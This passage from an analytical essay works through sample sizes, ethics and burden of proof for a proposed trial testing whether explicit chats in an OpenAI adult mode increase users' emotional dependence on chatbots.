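By convention, researchers make such a trial large enough to have 80 percent power at five percent significance. Five percent significance means that if explicit chats made no difference, the researchers would still find a difference about one time in 20. Power is the chance of detecting a difference of the size they were looking for, if it exists, so at 80 percent they would detect it four times out of five.

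For a difference in average scores, the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference measured in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the power. If d is 0.1, n is about 1,570. A difference this small would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile for dependence.

For a rare outcome, the trial compares the shares of people affected, p₁ and p₂:

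n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

To detect a rise in dependence from 0.15 to 0.30 percent, the trial would need about 15,600 people in each group. Even then, the expected number of dependent people would be only 23 in one group and 47 in the other. If 5 percent of participants dropped out, each group would lose about 780 people, many times the number of dependent people, and a few dozen dependent users among the dropouts could reverse the result.

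Whether the smaller trial is enough depends on how the harm is spread. If explicit chats made everyone slightly more dependent and dependence scores followed a bell curve, a shift of about 0.22 standard deviations would double the share of people above a cut-off from 0.15 to 0.3 percent. A trial with 1,570 people in each group would easily detect that shift. But if the chats seriously harmed one person in a thousand and left nearly everyone else unaffected, the average would barely move, and only the larger trial would have a decent chance of detecting the harm.

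OpenAI could study the rare cases more cheaply by recruiting people who already treat a chatbot as a partner. If, to use invented figures, 3 percent of them would become dependent with the warm version and 6 percent with the explicit one, about 745 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. OpenAI couldn't use the result to estimate how common dependence would be among all adult users, but the study would test the fear on the people for whom it is most plausible.

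OpenAI should be able to recruit enough participants, since two groups of 15,600 come to 31,200 people, or about one in 38,000 of its weekly users. Paying them, checking on them and tracking down the dropouts would cost a substantial amount, but very little for a company of this size.

A trial that found no difference would not prove that explicit chats were safe. If 0.15 percent of people became dependent in each of the two large groups, the margin of error would be about 0.09 percentage points. Explicit chats could then still make roughly 9,000 more people dependent for every 10 million users. OpenAI would have to decide before the trial whether it could accept a risk of that size.

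### Whether it would be ethical

OpenAI's advisers thought that explicit chats would harm some people, so a trial would expose participants to a suspected danger. Ethics committees allow this when experts are unsure whether the danger is real and participants understand the risk. The first condition seems to hold here because the evidence is so indirect. The trial could also recruit mainly adults who already have explicit chats elsewhere.

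The end of the trial is harder to justify. After six months, the researchers would take a chatbot away from people who might have come to love it, knowing from Replika how much distress that can cause. They could warn participants from the start, reduce access gradually and offer counselling, but they would have to give up the follow-up if they let people keep the chatbot. They would also need a board of outside clinicians with the power to stop the trial early.

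Excluding lonely or depressed people would make the trial safer but much less useful, because those are the people the advisers worried about. A sensible compromise would be to exclude people in an acute crisis, admit other vulnerable people and check on them more often. Researchers would also need to renew participants' consent during the trial, since anyone who becomes dependent partway through may find it hard to leave.

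Explicit chats are among the most private data people produce, and a leak could end marriages. The researchers would need to know how long people chatted and whether a scene was explicit, but for most purposes they wouldn't need to read it.

These precautions would be stricter than any OpenAI would face if it launched the feature without a trial. A company needs an ethics committee's approval to give explicit chats to 3,000 volunteers at a university, but not to sell them to 30 million customers. A launch would expose more people, with less monitoring and no comparison group, so anyone who considers the trial too dangerous should object even more to the launch.

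### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Researchers can use a trial to estimate how many people would become emotionally dependent because of explicit chats. Deciding how many would be too many is a value judgement that a trial can't settle. A threshold of zero would also rule out alcohol, video games and probably ChatGPT itself.

A usable threshold might be, for example, that OpenAI launches only if the trial rules out an increase of more than one dependent user per thousand. The large trial above could just meet this threshold if it found no difference, but a trial with 1,570 people in each group could not, because its margin of error for rare outcomes would be too wide. So someone has to choose the threshold before deciding the trial's size.

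OpenAI shouldn't choose the threshold alone, since it would profit from a lenient one. The Expert Council knows more about the harms, but OpenAI appoints its members and can overrule them. The council might also be too strict, because advisers get blamed for a suicide but never for preventing harmless use. It would be better for the council to propose a threshold in public, for people who use explicit chats and people who have been harmed by chatbots to comment on it, and for OpenAI to commit to one before it sees any data. A regulator could set the threshold with more legitimacy, though probably more slowly.

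Whoever sets the threshold should also apply it to ordinary chat, or explain why they would accept more people becoming dependent on a standard chatbot with a warmer personality than on adult mode.

### Who should have to prove what

While the data are missing, whether adult mode launches depends largely on who has the burden of proof. It stays on hold if OpenAI must show that explicit chats are safe, but it can launch now if critics must show that they are dangerous.

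Adler wanted OpenAI to prove its claims of safety, and there are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the company. It has the users, the records of their conversations and the money for a trial. People outside the company don't have the data to meet that burden. OpenAI would also earn the revenue, while users and their families would bear most of the harm.

The opposite view starts from adults' freedom to choose. A demand for proof of safety can also continue indefinitely, because no trial can rule out every harm. It may reward delay, since OpenAI can avoid controversy by never collecting evidence if a lack of it is enough to keep the feature on hold. Adults whom the feature would not have harmed then have no way to challenge the decision.

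Courts deal with a similar problem by separating the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. If adult mode were treated the same way, OpenAI should have to run the trial and publish it, because it can do so cheaply and others can't. It should have to show only that the risk falls below a threshold fixed in advance, not that nobody will ever be harmed. Critics would then have to accept a result below the threshold or say what was wrong with the trial.

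Other researchers could begin without OpenAI. Kirk and colleagues ran their trial of nearly 2,000 people on a model that anyone can download, and a university could run a similar trial with an explicit chatbot if its ethics committee agreed. The results might not fully apply to ChatGPT, which many people already confide in, but they would be far better evidence than what exists now.

The duty to produce evidence also needs a deadline. Designing the trial, running it for six months and following people for another three might take about two years. If OpenAI has published neither a plan nor a result by spring 2028, it can no longer cite missing evidence in good faith, because it will have chosen not to look for any. It could still refuse to launch adult mode because of its age checks or its reputation, but it should say so.
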